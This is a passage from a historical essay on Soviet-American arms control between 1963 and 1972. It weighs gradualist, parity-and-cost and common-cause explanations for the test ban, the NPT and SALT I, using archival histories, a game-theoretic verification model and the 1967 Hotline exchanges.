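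The Senate vote is evidence about the terms, though, not about the decision to negotiate, because Johnson had announced the talks a year earlier. It also doesn't show that Congress would have refused to fund more offensive missiles. Kissinger did have doubts about that in the autumn of 1972, after SALT I was signed, when he and other officials were choosing a common ceiling to propose for SALT II. The Soviet total of about 2,500 missiles and bombers would be easiest to negotiate, but the United States had 2,200, and he was unsure whether Congress would pay for the difference. He may have had this doubt earlier, but we would need more evidence to conclude that he had it in 1969.

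### Was the Soviet Union short of money?

Khrushchev talked about saving money. In 1963 he told Western negotiators that the Soviet Union had enough missiles and suggested freezing or cutting military budgets. Moscow soon announced a cut to its own, and in January 1964 it proposed that all countries reduce their military budgets by 10 to 15 percent. American officials could not tell how much any of this meant. ACDA's deputy director complained that the published Soviet military budget consisted of "sixteen words and one sum".

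Soviet military spending was a heavy burden, which the CIA estimated in 1978 at 11 to 13 percent of national output. But the size of a burden does not show when a government will stop bearing it, and Johnson and McNamara overlooked this. In *First Steps toward SALT, 1966–1969*, Cameron finds them far too optimistic that Moscow would concede nuclear superiority to the United States because an arms race would strain the Soviet economy. In his account, they assumed that any modernising country would put living standards ahead of other goals, as they thought an American government would. He sees the same assumption behind the bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to make the war too damaging for Hanoi to continue.

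On the Soviet side, parity explains much more than cost does. The freeze proposed in 1964 would have spared the Soviet leaders most of the cost of the next eight years, but they chose to keep building until they had parity and negotiate afterwards. Cost may have mattered more to them once they had caught up, when further missiles would have brought less. It probably also mattered more for ABMs, where their rival had better electronics.

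### Why arms control is rare

Almost any two rivals could save money by limiting their arms, yet they seldom agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain this with a mathematical model. They argue that rivals hold back because inspectors may learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base contains no banned missiles can also show an enemy how to attack the base. The more common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

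An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that neither side would gain by cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which they call the security requirement.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements work. A monitor and a builder dispute something worth 10 units in the long run. If they race, the monitor ends up with 7 and the builder with 1, and the race destroys the other 2. If the builder arms in secret, it can expect 8. Each attempt to do so reduces its payoff by 0.18 and succeeds one time in five. Both sides value the next period's gains at 90 percent of this period's.

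The builder's expected gain from an attempt is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 1) − 0.18, or 1.08, but it risks losing the reward for keeping the agreement. The monitor can offer a reward of at most 2, the amount that a race would destroy. It withdraws the reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone can then see the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the builder's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) × 2. This equals 1.08 when *p* is 0.5, so the monitor needs at least an even chance of detecting a failed attempt.

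Inspectors can raise that chance, but they also make the security requirement apply. The builder can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth 2.2 to it, so the agreement must give it at least that much. (The sum is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1, minus 0.2 for the cost, which it pays a period earlier.) That leaves at most 7.8 for the monitor. If the inspectors' discoveries make a race worth more than 7.8 to the monitor, it does better by racing. In the table, the builder loses whatever the monitor gains from those discoveries.

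| Means of checking | Chance of detection | Value of a race to the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak satellites | 0.3 | 7.0 | No agreement, because cheating pays |
| Good satellites | 0.6 | 7.0 | Agreement without inspectors |
| Inspectors who learn few secrets | 0.7 | 7.4 | Agreement with inspectors |
| Inspectors who learn many secrets | 0.7 | 8.0 | No agreement, because the monitor prefers a race |

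In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded. In 1964 the Americans thought they needed inspectors, but Moscow refused to accept them. American officials also worried that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal American designs. Satellites then improved, and the negotiators turned from missiles to launchers, which satellites could count. In the table, the two governments moved from the bottom row to the second.

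This helps the case against the gradualists, because the model does not require trust. Two governments that suspect the worst of each other can still reach an agreement if each can see enough of what the other is doing. But the explanation has historical problems. The appendix dates SALT I to 1979 instead of 1972, which almost doubles the time in which satellites could have changed the situation. The explanation also underrates what Washington could already see. ACDA's historians called American intelligence on strategic forces "excellent" in 1964, and said that their own agency was readier to rely on it than the CIA or the Pentagon was. In the week before the freeze offer, Bundy suggested in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that American surveillance alone might be enough to verify a reduction in strategic weapons or a ban on deploying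 ABMs. Satellites may have improved a good deal by 1972, but before then at least some senior officials thought some limits could be verified without inspectors.

The model can also account for parity, though Coe and Vaynman do not apply it to SALT in this way. They point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, fifty secret missiles would matter less against a rival with over a thousand than against one with a hundred. If successful cheating is worth 6 to the builder instead of 8, its expected gain falls from 1.08 to 0.72, while its expected loss under the weak satellites is 0.79. An agreement is then possible even with the same satellites, so the growth of both arsenals could have made SALT easier to verify.

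The model is also awkward for the parity-and-cost view. Coe and Vaynman argue that a government that believes in superiority should still want to spend as little as possible on it. In principle, Washington could have won Soviet consent to a freeze in 1964 by making concessions on something else, such as Germany. It is hard to imagine what concessions would have been enough, or how Johnson would have persuaded the Senate and West Germany to accept them. But if the difficulty was finding an acceptable trade, it was partly political, and inequality in missiles did not absolutely rule out an agreement.

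### Seeking an advantage

Maurer's evidence shows that Nixon's officials wanted arms control to bring both stability and advantage. In his account, arms control promotes stability by limiting weapons that tempt either side to strike first, and it gains advantage by limiting the opponent more than oneself. In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could fix the strategic relationship in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

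Laird and Packard were much more interested in gaining an American advantage. They believed that American computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better ABM system than anything the Soviet Union could build. They expected a treaty to hold back Soviet deployment until American technology was ready and Congress was more receptive. After American demands for four ABM sites to the Soviet Union's one, and then two to one, had failed, they proposed placing short-range interceptors beside every American missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality on ABMs.

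The advocates of advantage got some of what they wanted. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to keep testing ABM components and to do research on more exotic ones. It also allowed either party to withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Soviet delegates and the American supporters of stability thought this clause unnecessary, but Pentagon and White House officials insisted on it. Its wording follows that of the Partial Test Ban, but on Maurer's account its supporters wanted a way out of the treaty, a motive that did not come from the earlier agreements.

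This evidence partly supports the parity-and-cost view. Officials were calculating what they could gain, and there is little sign that earlier cooperation had softened them. But they did not accept parity as permanent. Nixon had promised conservative voters in 1968 that he would restore American superiority. He settled for equality on ABMs because Moscow insisted on it and Congress would not pay for much more.

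### Date, form and success

Parity explains well why Moscow became willing to talk, but much less well why the talks began in November 1969. The two governments had agreed to them by July 1968, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia and a change of president account for most of the delay. Before that, as Cameron shows, the Johnson White House was unwilling to accept talks based on parity because it feared the reaction at home. So the military balance had to change, and then American politicians had to be willing to admit it. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, including changes of leader, can itself make arms control possible. Nixon's arrival in 1969 might be an example, but Khrushchev's fall in 1964 also brought uncertainty and did not lead to a strategic agreement.

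Arms agreements do not always require equality, either. Maurer cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. In SALT I, the Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers. Both deals depended on negotiators finding inequalities that roughly cancelled out. Parity made such a deal easier to find in 1972, but the delegations still had to work it out, and they spent most of a year on the ratio of ABM sites alone.

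The cost argument explains SALT I's ABM Treaty better than its Interim Agreement. The treaty spared both governments a large new expense, but the Interim Agreement left them free to keep spending on better missiles. The Pentagon's historians think the SALT agreements made the arms race worse in this respect, because they left the competition in MIRVs and accuracy open. If the two governments had mainly wanted to save money on offensive weapons, they would probably have restricted at least some of that competition.

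The gradualists' best argument against the parity view concerns the form of the agreement. Parity did not require a separate treaty on defences, and Bundy's list of January 1964 already included one. He described it as "comparable to the nuclear weapons in space agreement", meaning the UN resolution of three months earlier. A senior official was therefore using a small agreement as the model for a strategic one years before parity. Johnson left a separate ABM agreement out of his public offer, so the model had no immediate effect.

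## The common-cause view: one set of political interests produced them all

The common-cause view explains both the 1963 agreements and SALT by the two powers' shared political interests, above all in keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Parity cannot explain the 1963 agreements, because the United States was still far ahead when the two governments signed them.

A shared interest can make small agreements look like the cause of large ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all pairs of rivals share some serious worry. Each of these pairs has an 80 percent chance of making a small agreement and a 50 percent chance of making a large one later. For the other pairs, the chances are 10 percent and 5 percent. Within each group, a small agreement has no effect on the chance of a large one. Yet 45 percent of the pairs that made a small agreement later make a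 large one, compared with 13 percent of those that did not. Anyone who looked only at the agreements would conclude that small ones more than triple the chance of a large one. The apparent effect disappears if we compare only the pairs that share the worry, because half of them reach a large agreement whether or not they made a small one.

Nobody can make that comparison, because there was only one pair of superpowers. The evidence has to come from what leaders wanted out of each agreement and whether they wanted the same things in 1963, 1968 and 1972.

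### The test ban and the German question

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, under American, British and French occupation. Khrushchev demanded in 1958 and again in 1961 that the Western powers leave. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that he did so because he was worried about Germany, though many people thought he was testing American nerve. No treaty had confirmed Germany's division, and a West Germany with its own nuclear weapons might try to reverse it. In Cameron's summary of the argument, Soviet pressure on Berlin was an indirect warning about this danger, and Western leaders understood it. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought the Soviets might treat a West German move towards an independent nuclear force as grounds for war.

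Trachtenberg's chapter *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975*, in a history edited by Leffler and Westad (2010), describes the bargain Kennedy wanted. The United States would recognise the Soviet Union's special position in Eastern Europe and make sure West Germany did not become a nuclear power. In return, the Soviet Union would accept the status quo in Central Europe, especially in Berlin. But when Soviet leaders realised in mid-1961 what Kennedy wanted, they concluded that he was making concessions because he feared war, and they kept the Berlin crisis going to see what else he would offer. Kennedy also had to win over the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who worried that giving up the nuclear option would be the first step towards a neutrality imposed by the two powers.

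In Cameron's account, Khrushchev gave up on confrontation after his failure in Cuba, and the test ban then allowed both governments to restrain West Germany without singling it out. A country that could not test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to develop a first bomb. During the talks, the two sides also reached an unwritten understanding that linked West Germany's nuclear status to West Berlin's security. West Germany would have less reason to want nuclear weapons if the Soviets left West Berlin alone, and forgoing them would help keep the city safe. Trachtenberg writes that the treaty came to represent "a whole web of understandings".

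Time's *Cold War*, a report from the summer of 1963, describes the West German government's fear that the test ban, combined with a non-aggression formula, would raise East Germany's diplomatic status and make reunification less likely. Kennedy replied that countries which do not recognise each other still sign treaties together, as the United States and China had done over Laos. His government also agreed to keep a sizeable force in Germany more or less permanently. West Germany would have put that commitment at risk by building a nuclear bomb.

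This reading suggests that the deadlock over inspections was not the only reason the treaty left out underground tests. If the purpose was to hinder countries without nuclear weapons, the two powers lost little by this omission, since a newcomer would find underground testing difficult. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground.

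But an unwritten understanding is hard to verify, and the treaty does not mention Germany. Scholars still disagree about whether Bonn seriously wanted nuclear weapons. Ralph Dietl's *Equal Security* (2013), a history of what SALT meant for Western Europe, calls Trachtenberg's explanation of the Cold War clear and convincing but says it "remains contested". The test ban also did nothing to restrain China, which refused to sign it.

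### China's bomb and the multilateral force

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The test alarmed American officials partly because of the example it set. The CIA considered China to be "near the margin of bare subsistence", so many richer countries could presumably build a bomb too. McNamara's list of countries that might acquire nuclear weapons in the near term included China, West Germany, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel.

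A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, reported to Johnson in January 1965. It feared that the United States would lose influence in Asia and the Middle East as regional powers such as India and Egypt acquired nuclear weapons. It also thought it would be "unrealistic" to expect Germany and other European countries not to acquire them too once that happened. In other words, the committee doubted that the 1963 understanding could survive if nuclear weapons spread elsewhere.

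The obvious remedy was a treaty against proliferation, but it conflicted with Washington's plan for West Germany. American officials had designed the Multilateral Force, a planned nuclear fleet, to give West Germany a part in NATO's nuclear operations while the United States kept a veto over the weapons. They hoped West Germany would then not want its own. The Soviet Union saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies from an American research organisation, treats the resolution of this dispute, between 1964 and 1966, as a separate bilateral agreement. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Washington could not move on a treaty until it had decided to drop the fleet, which almost all European governments also opposed.

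Cameron dates the compromise to the second half of 1966, after more Chinese tests and further evidence that India was moving towards a weapon. It had three parts:

- Washington let the Multilateral Force die quietly, and Moscow stopped insisting that it renounce the fleet in public.
- Moscow accepted that West Germany would have a permanent seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies consult on nuclear policy but own no weapons.
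- Washington loosened the wording of the NPT's first two articles so that they did not forbid existing NATO arrangements, under which allied forces trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. Moscow stopped asking for language that would.

In January 1967 ACDA's director, Foster, assured the West German ambassador that the treaty would permit whatever it did not prohibit. The National Security Archive adds that American officials wanted to avoid "rubbing" Soviet noses in arrangements aimed at targets in the Soviet bloc. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* attributes the treaty's success to a text that satisfied both superpowers, both alliances and the neutral countries. Each side had to know what the other would tolerate, which a gradualist could fairly call a negotiating habit, but neither had to trust the other's intentions.

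The two governments' fears differed somewhat, however. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews of recent work on proliferation, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow's main concern was Germany all along. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that the treaty "is directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union refrained from criticising India when it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Washington's concern was much broader, extending to Asia and the Middle East, but the two governments' shared concern about West Germany was enough for them to agree on a treaty.

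### Collusion

Coe and Vaynman give a more general explanation in "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), a separate paper from their work on why arms control is rare. Scholars usually describe the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that each account is incomplete without the other. Some countries will want nuclear weapons whatever the rest do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. This is practical only if most countries comply voluntarily. A superpower might be willing to pressure three or four governments, for example, but not fifteen.

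The superpowers also have to act together, because if only one restrained its allies, it would bear the burden while the other took advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion instead of cooperation because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of particular countries.

The same argument is meant to explain why there was no such treaty in the 1950s, when each superpower still hoped to gain by letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired them and became more troublesome allies, and both superpowers decided the practice did them more harm than good. Coe and Vaynman support their account with documents from the NPT negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

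Nuti doubts the part about timing. He accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the wording of Article I, but thinks French and Chinese behaviour was at most a contributing cause. Another reviewer in the forum, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier cooperation such as the Partial Test Ban fits in. This is a serious problem for treating collusion as the common cause, because China tested its first bomb more than a year after the test ban, and Coe and Vaynman themselves say the superpowers saw advantages in selective proliferation until well into the 1960s. Their explanation works for the NPT but not for the earlier test ban. Trachtenberg's explanation does cover 1963, because the danger over Germany was already acute by then.

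### Cameron's three challenges

Cameron's 2020 essay is the most complete version of the common-cause view because it also covers SALT. He argues that American leaders used arms control as one tool among several to contain political challenges that might upset the balance of power and lead to war. They gradually found that Soviet leaders shared many of their anxieties.

| Challenge | What the two powers feared | Agreement it bears on most |
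|---|---|---|
| The future of Berlin and Germany | A nuclear West Germany and a war over the division of Europe | Partial Test Ban |
| The spread of power, and of nuclear technology, to former colonies | New nuclear states that could resist both superpowers or draw them into regional wars | NPT |
| Discontent with the costs of the Cold War, within both alliances and at home | Allies that went their own way and publics that withdrew support | SALT I |

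SALT fits this scheme partly because Soviet parity could weaken NATO. By 1967 American diplomats worried that the Soviet build-up would make Europeans doubt whether the United States would go to war for them. The Europeans might then make their own terms with Moscow or build their own nuclear weapons, as France had. A limit on Soviet missiles would keep the balance from shifting further and so help to preserve the guarantee that kept West Germany non-nuclear. By late 1970 Nixon also needed a diplomatic success for domestic political reasons, and the White House sped up the talks to get one.

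This account explains why arms control failed to restrain new technology, as Schelling complained in 1985. The failure to limit MIRVs was a serious defect if SALT was meant to make both arsenals safer, but MIRVs were useful if its aim was political. American officials had told their allies that the United States was ahead, and they wanted to keep some visible advantage while giving up the lead in launchers. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter".

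Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, wrote in 1976 that the accords served the superpowers' joint interest in maintaining "the existing distribution of power". Many Europeans had the same impression at the time. Dietl quotes a West German paper, prepared for a 1969 conference of ambassadors, that described treaties like the NPT as static by nature and favouring whatever already exists.

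Bull's remark is probably true, but it is too broad to settle the causal question. The two powers already wanted to stay on top in the 1950s, when they agreed on very little, and in 1964, when Moscow refused the freeze. A constant interest cannot explain why agreements came when they did. The three challenges in the table explain the timing better, but each bears mainly on a different agreement, so relying on them makes the explanation look less like a single common cause. The common-cause view is also weaker on the Soviet side of SALT. Moscow had plenty of trouble in Eastern Europe in 1968, but Cameron, following the historian Vladislav Zubok, attributes its interest in the talks to a desire to turn growing military power into diplomatic standing, which is close to the parity-and-cost view.

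### Did a settlement over Germany make SALT easier?

The agreements of 1963–1968 might have helped SALT by settling the dispute over West Berlin. The United States had relied on nuclear superiority to make its promise to defend the city believable. Once the Soviets stopped threatening the city, Washington had less need of superiority and could more easily accept equal limits. If so, political interests produced the small agreements, but the agreements would still be a cause of SALT because they removed an obstacle to it, even if neither government trusted the other any more than before.

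The best evidence for this is the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet with German sailors. It was among Soviet diplomats' first complaints when they rejected the freeze in 1964. The plan was dead by the end of 1966, and the NPT then barred the two powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone else. It is hard to imagine Moscow accepting a ceiling on its own missiles while NATO assembled such a fleet. But ending the plan was not enough to start talks, which the Soviets put off for well over a year afterwards. The NPT also may not have been what ended it. The National Security Archive says the fleet was already becoming a "non-issue" by August 1965, more than a year before the compromise that Cameron describes and well before serious drafting of the treaty began.

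The German question was also far from settled by 1968. Bonn did not sign the NPT when it opened and did not ratify it until 1975. The four occupying powers signed their agreement on Berlin on 3 September 1971. The Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes Nixon as saying that reunifying the city was "not feasible", and describes his aim as a constructive relationship that accepted its division. According to Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, the back channel that produced the SALT bargain of May 1971 also produced the agreement on access to Berlin. The missile bargain came first, so the Berlin agreement cannot have been a precondition for it. The two look more like parts of the same negotiation, as we would expect on the common-cause view.

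A defender of the content argument can reply that SALT needed only calm in Berlin, not a signed agreement, and Berlin had been calm since 1963. I find this fairly persuasive about the American side.

The Soviet side is less clear, and SALT itself reopened European questions. Dietl shows that the talks raised the issue of American aircraft and missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. West European governments feared that Washington might bargain these weapons away and held secret meetings of their own experts to protect their interests.

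### Common ground with the other two views

Nuti's objection to Coe and Vaynman would nearly merge the common-cause and parity-and-cost views. He argues that parity and mutual vulnerability forced the superpowers to accept the status quo in Europe, and that non-proliferation was partly a result of this, which would make parity the common cause. This again depends on what parity means. By Cameron's account, Kennedy had realised by the time of the test ban that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. If that counts as parity, it can explain the agreements of 1963 but not why SALT took six more years to open. Defining parity as similar numbers of missiles can explain the delay, but then the test ban came too early to be a result of parity. A combined account needs both vulnerability, as the reason to settle political disputes, and rough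 equality in numbers, as the condition for limiting missiles.

The common-cause and gradualist views overlap on how the two governments discovered their shared interests. Cameron stresses that this took years of patient diplomacy, and that the strategy looks much clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Two governments cannot act on a common interest if neither knows that the other has it. The negotiations over the test ban and the NPT may have helped each learn what the other feared most, although Washington already had a strong indication of Moscow's fears from the Berlin crises.

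## Whether the agreements built trust or slowed the rivalry, 1963–1968

If the gradualists are right, the two governments trusted each other more in 1968 than in 1963. The other two views could be right even if trust did not change. Leaders' statements are poor evidence of trust, because leaders often had reasons to sound friendlier or warier than they were, but trust should also show in conduct. A government that has come to trust its rival will accept risks it used to refuse, for example by asking for fewer inspectors even though its ability to detect cheating has not improved. It will also interpret the rival's ambiguous acts more charitably. Signing an agreement does not by itself show trust, because a government may sign even when it expects its rival to cheat, if the cheating would do little harm.

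The political scientist Deborah Larson offers a testable version of the gradualist hypothesis in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (1997). She argues that two rivals can overcome distrust through a series of step-by-step agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much. The United States and the Soviet Union had many chances to do this after 1963, since they discussed many more small measures than they adopted.

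### The small measures that failed

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history describes the measures in this table. Fissile material is the plutonium and enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need.

| Measure | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A telegraph link | Agreed, 1963 |
| Partial Test Ban | No tests in places where each side could detect them from outside | Agreed, 1963 |
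| UN resolution on weapons in orbit | No weapons in a place where Washington had no plans for them | Adopted, 1963 |
| Cuts in fissile material production | Parallel announcements, without inspection | Announced, April 1964 |
| Complete cut-off of fissile material for weapons | Inspectors at declared plants, and searches for hidden ones | Moscow refused |
| Observation posts at airfields, railways and roads | Foreign observers watching for a surprise attack | Moscow tied them to the future of Germany |
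| Paired destruction of B-47 and Tu-16 bombers | 30 ageing aircraft a month for two years | Moscow refused |
| Nuclear freeze in Central Europe | Control posts, and limits on NATO's weapons there | Washington refused |

The successful measures needed no inspectors and left both governments with everything they relied on. The cut-off would have kept Moscow behind, because its stocks were much smaller than the American ones. Soviet officials also objected that inspection might reveal the size of those stocks. American support was conditional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a cut-off might then no longer favor the United States.

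The proposal for observation posts failed for a different reason, the two sides' disagreement about Germany. Khrushchev had told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that he favoured the posts, and the Americans and British responded well. But in 1964 Soviet diplomats would discuss them only together with removing nuclear weapons from Germany and cutting foreign troops there. The common-cause view would lead us to expect such a disagreement to block a small measure like this one.

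The bomber proposal is harder to explain. It would have required almost no sacrifice, since both aircraft were becoming obsolete, and American officials liked it partly because it would give the two sides some practice in verification. A gradualist would have designed something similar. Yet Moscow rejected it as too trivial, so apparently a measure could require too little to be worth agreeing on. The Pentagon retired its B-47s anyway, keeping them in storage until 1967 in case the idea was revived.

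The production cuts of April 1964 come closest to Osgood's method of reciprocated concessions. Johnson had already announced in January that he was closing four plutonium reactors and reducing uranium production by 25 percent. In April he promised further cuts of 20 percent for plutonium and 40 percent for uranium over four years, while Khrushchev and the British prime minister announced their own reductions by prior arrangement. Nobody inspected any of these cuts, and ACDA's historians doubted that the Soviet Union kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. Later that year Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised the same doubt in the Committee of Principals, which agreed that safeguards were needed.

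In this case, a returned concession left American officials wanting more proof, the opposite of what the gradualist view predicts. They had no way to find out whether Moscow had cheated. Osgood had anticipated this problem when he advised governments to make their initiatives as easy to verify as possible. The parallel cuts in military budgets also ended badly, with Soviet officials accusing Washington of breaking a tacit agreement when American spending rose because of the Vietnam War.

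### Conduct after the test ban

The Joint Chiefs set out their terms for accepting the Partial Test Ban a week after its signature. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* (1963), they assumed that the Soviet Union would use any reasonably safe opportunity to test in secret, and they asked how much that would matter. They decided that whatever Moscow learned by cheating would be a minor factor in the military balance, provided that the United States took four precautions, or safeguards:

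- a comprehensive and aggressive programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere at short notice;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The third safeguard reflected a fear that the Soviet Union would suddenly renounce the treaty and begin a long series of atmospheric tests. The precedent was September 1961, when, according to CNA, Moscow ended an informal halt to testing that had lasted nearly three years.

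General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that superiors had put no unusual pressure on the chiefs, but he made clear that their support depended on the safeguards, Time reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls the safeguards key to winning the Senate's approval. The administration therefore had to promise to keep developing weapons through underground tests to get the treaty ratified.

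McNamara told senators that the test ban could widen the American lead. According to Cameron, he also told West German Chancellor Adenauer in private that both their countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty. The Joint Chiefs were less optimistic in their technical assessment. They thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up, while Soviet scientists could probably close the gap in low-yield weapons by testing underground. McNamara was trying to win votes and reassure an ally, so the Chiefs' assessment is probably the better guide to what officials believed. The Chiefs supported the treaty largely for political reasons, including the hope that it would divide the Soviet Union from China.

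Their most serious reservation was that the treaty would cause "a euphoria in the West" and weaken its willingness to pay for defence. Dodge (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute. She argues that the arms control process has never had the power to improve relations between enemies by itself, and that American faith in it led Washington to give up its nuclear superiority in the 1960s. The years after 1963 support the first claim better than the second. The United States did stop adding missiles later in the decade, but in 1963 officials were already questioning the need for more because of the expense, and the safeguards show they did not expect the treaty to restrain Moscow.

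The treaty also did not slow testing very much. The four nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. Testing then "simply went underground", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which calculates that 54 percent of all American tests between 1945 and 1980 took place after 1963. That implies an average yearly American rate about 30 percent higher than before the treaty. However, the earlier period includes the three years of the informal halt. Without them, the rate after 1963 is only about 10 percent higher.

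Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers chose partial measures that let their own arms race continue. The usual reply is that the test ban reduced radioactive fallout and made it harder for other countries to develop a first bomb. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant public health success, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty was less effective at preventing new nuclear states, since it did not stop China. Both benefits were real, but they do not address Myrdal's objection about the arms race. The Archive agrees with her there, concluding that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

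Some of those underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air. A leak that crossed a border could breach the treaty, which gave each government a chance to accuse the other. The National Security Archive found that they instead followed a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise such incidents. Their shared wish to keep testing explains this more simply than trust does, although trust should also lead governments to interpret each other's leaks charitably. Washington in particular also wanted to avoid public criticism of nuclear tests in general.

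### The Hotline in June 1967

The Hotline is a better place to look for trust, because messages between leaders in a crisis are useful only if the recipient at least partly believes them. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian dates the first substantive message to 7:59 a.m. in Washington on 5 June 1967. Israel had gone to war that morning with Egypt and other Arab states that the Soviet Union supported. The link carried twenty messages before the fighting ended on 10 June.

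In *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, Simon and Simon (2017) point out that Moscow did not use the Hotline during the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most. Kosygin's first message was so vague that they suspect the Soviet leaders had drafted it before the fighting began, perhaps to gain time for the Arab armies.

The next day Johnson complained about Soviet press reports that American aircraft were taking part in the war. "You know where our carriers are," he told Kosygin. American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept trying to disprove it.

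The Hotline worked best on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and boats attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson used it to tell Kosygin, who had not yet heard of the attack. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson so. The next day Rusk told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had used the Hotline "for the purpose for which it was invented". Sudden American military activity near the fighting could have looked like intervention, but the Soviet leaders accepted Johnson's explanation. This is the clearest example from 1963 to 1968 of a small agreement helping one side to read the other's conduct charitably.

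Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten Johnson. Israeli forces were advancing into Syria, and he warned that the Soviet Union would take whatever steps were necessary, "including military", if they did not stop. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* describes the response in the White House Situation Room. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". McNamara then asked whether to turn the American Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Thompson and the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, agreed that it should turn. Johnson made no threat in his replies. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and asked him to use his influence with Syria, which Kosygin did. The two leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours.

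The Americans mainly learned the value of self-control. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson says the crisis showed how important it was for the president to keep his cool, and adds that some senior officials later wondered whether they should have let the Israelis go on to Damascus. Kosygin drew a different lesson. He and Johnson both spoke well of the Hotline when they met at Glassboro two weeks after the war, but he declined Johnson's suggestion of a yearly summit because Johnson could use the Hotline whenever he wished to talk. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow saw the Hotline as one diplomatic channel among many, with no special value as a sign of goodwill.

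They also doubt that such a link suits negotiation, because written exchanges between heads of government are cumbersome and diplomats may not be able to keep up with them. On 6 June Soviet diplomats at the UN in New York were so far behind events that a deputy foreign minister called them on an open telephone line. The Hotline was clearly useful in 1967, but it did not require much trust, since leaders could use it to threaten as easily as to reassure.

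### Vietnam and the Outer Space Treaty

Relations between the two countries had been poor for two years by then. The State Department's Office of the Historian traces the decline to February 1965, when Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. Mobs attacked the American embassy in Moscow that month and again in March, clearly with official guidance. In August the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, reported that the Soviet government had put a "freeze" on relations. The CIA expected the freeze to last as long as the new policy on Vietnam helped Moscow compete with China for influence among Communist parties.

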